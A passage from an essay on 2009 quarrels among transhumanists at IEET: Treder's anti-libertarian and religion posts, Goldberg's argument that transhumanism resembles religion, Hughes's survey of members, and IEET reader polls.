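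Treder most likely started the quarrel among transhumanists with "No More Libertarians", posted on 19 July 2009. Hughes wrote only that the quarrel began when Treder called out Thiel's essay, but none of Treder's other titles that month mentions libertarians. Treder opened the post by asking whether anyone could remember when libertarians "stood for something good". Within hours a link to it had reached a mailing list about peer-to-peer production. Bauwens (2009) mostly agreed there, in *Interesting Anti-Libertarian Piece by Mike Treder*, but made an exception for the mutualists, a small group of libertarians that included the writer Kevin Carson.

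Anissimov, who had just answered Treder's essay on the Singularity, then replied to him about Thiel. Next, the widely read blog Instapundit joined in, and its readers came to IEET's site to argue. The writers R. U. Sirius and Phil Bowermaster wrote accounts of the dispute. Gizmodo ended its coverage with Bowermaster's remark that politics was one area where transhumanists consistently disappointed him.

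Hughes enjoyed the debate at first. On 25 July he reported in the IEET newsletter that Treder's thoughts on Thiel had produced a "frothy debate about the history of hierarchy and the state". By the next issue, at the start of August, he had lost patience. He called Thiel's commentary "execrable" and the blog "Instamoron", and asked whether "he said/he said" was what passed for politics among transhumanists and singularitarians. He wanted them to talk about health care reform, 10 per cent unemployment, the resistance in Iran and the climate, and to work on projects such as funding for research on life extension. He was happy to see the people who wanted to live on ocean platforms go.

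Hughes was right that the argument did little for any of those causes, but Treder had a reason to start it. If influential supporters of life extension also want to escape democratic politics, then the movement itself disagrees about democratic control of the technology, which IEET existed to promote.

### Religion, and who belonged

Meanwhile, on 24 July, Treder asked in "Transhumanism as Religion" whether transhumanists hold beliefs that amount to an alternative to traditional religion and, if so, whether that is necessarily bad. He was writing about a talk by Steven Goldberg, a law professor at Georgetown University. The Immanent Frame, a blog about religion, dated the talk to March 2009, but Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, gave 24 April. IEET's newsletter also placed the workshop, held at Arizona State University, in late April.

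Goldberg wrote about the separation of church and state. The US Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion, so public schools may not teach one as the truth. This gives transhumanists who want their ideas taught there a reason to deny that transhumanism is a religion. Goldberg, who was not a transhumanist, advised them to accept the comparison with religion instead. They could give up on the public schools and compete openly with Christianity and other faiths for people's private convictions. More radically, they could claim to have found a truth so important that the state ought to fund and teach it, and argue for changing the constitutional rules. He thought either course was more honest than pretending that transhumanism was like the material in a chemistry course, and he asked why anyone should take it seriously if it was not a candidate for ultimate truth.

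The last step of Goldberg's argument is the weak one. People take feminism and environmentalism seriously without treating them as either sciences or religions, and the technoprogressive position is a similar political programme. Her argument is stronger against transhumanists who promise an end to death or the arrival of godlike minds.

It is uncertain whether Treder agreed with Goldberg. The summary of Treder's post in the IEET newsletter doesn't answer either question, and the passage in The Immanent Frame is Goldberg's and doesn't include Treder's opinion. A week earlier, though, Treder had criticized singularitarians by comparing them to Christian millenarians.

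Three days after the post on religion, Treder asked in "Drawing Lines" whether a true technoprogressive must be an atheist, and answered "no -- but it helps". He did not object to faith as a private comfort, but thought that people who used it as a primary source of knowledge would struggle to fit in at IEET. Technoprogressives might disagree about how urgently to respond to global warming, he wrote, but anyone who denied that humans were causing it could not expect to be taken seriously. He ruled out biblical creation as an explanation for why the universe's physical constants suit human life, but not the hypothesis that everyone lives in a computer simulation, which some of his colleagues took seriously. He considered a single world government open to debate, but called leaving everything to the free market "pretty much a non-starter".

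He ended by writing that policy makers need to imagine future conditions, but that "projection is not the same as prediction" and they should not become too attached to any one vision of the future.

Two days later he published "Blurring Lines", in which, according to IEET, he wrote that he had chosen the earlier essay's title badly. He said it suggested that he wanted sharp distinctions between what technoprogressives should and should not believe, when he had only meant to ask whether to draw any. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay. In it he announced limits on acceptable argument and declared that "some things are not negotiable", so readers could get that impression without the title.

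Hughes returned to Goldberg's question in January 2010, citing a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association. Of those who answered, 93 per cent expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Two-thirds called themselves atheist, agnostic, secular humanist or non-theist, and about a quarter were religious in some way, including 8 per cent who were Christian. Only about 1 per cent gave transhumanism itself as their religion. These figures show that few members already thought as Goldberg recommended, but they don't rebut his view, which was about how transhumanists ought to see themselves.

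Hughes found a better reason for the comparison in the ideas themselves. His main example was Bostrom's simulation hypothesis. If superintelligent beings eventually run huge numbers of simulated civilisations, simulated lives will far outnumber original ones, so any given person is probably living in a simulation. Whoever runs it could watch everything, suspend the apparent laws of nature and provide an afterlife. Hughes concluded that the argument leads from naturalistic assumptions to "a kind of naturalistic God". Two of IEET's leaders also belonged to the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that expects intelligence to spread through the universe and become godlike.

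He described himself as an atheist Buddhist, and named Treder and the philosopher Russell Blackford as passionate advocates of atheism. He thought none of these positions betrayed scientific thinking "in principle", and he expected the tension between them to last. His example makes Treder's distinction between simulation and creation seem less sharp, because a simulator and a creator could do many of the same things and differ mainly in the kind of argument people offer for each.

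### The readers

IEET, which regularly polled visitors to its site, reported on 14 July 2009 that 49 per cent of respondents called themselves both technoprogressive and transhumanist, 24 per cent transhumanist only and 12 per cent technoprogressive only. Nearly three-quarters therefore accepted the transhumanist label. The largest group described themselves as Treder did, so many of the people he was criticizing would have regarded him as a fellow transhumanist.

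Readers were also hopeful. Respondents to a May poll wanted by a wide margin to stay youthful indefinitely, IEET reported, and in July they overwhelmingly supported expansion into space. A poll reported on 1 August asked about civilisation's chances of surviving to the end of the century, and according to IEET, respondents chose each positive or neutral answer more often than any negative one.

These polls reflect only the views of readers who chose to answer, and a link from a blog as large as Instapundit could change the audience from one week to the next. Turnout could also be low. IEET counted 128 voters in a December 2008 poll on the financial crisis. Respondents were nearly as cautious about geoengineering as Treder was. IEET reported in June 2009 that only a third wanted to start as soon as possible, and 47 per cent said they could not decide without more study.
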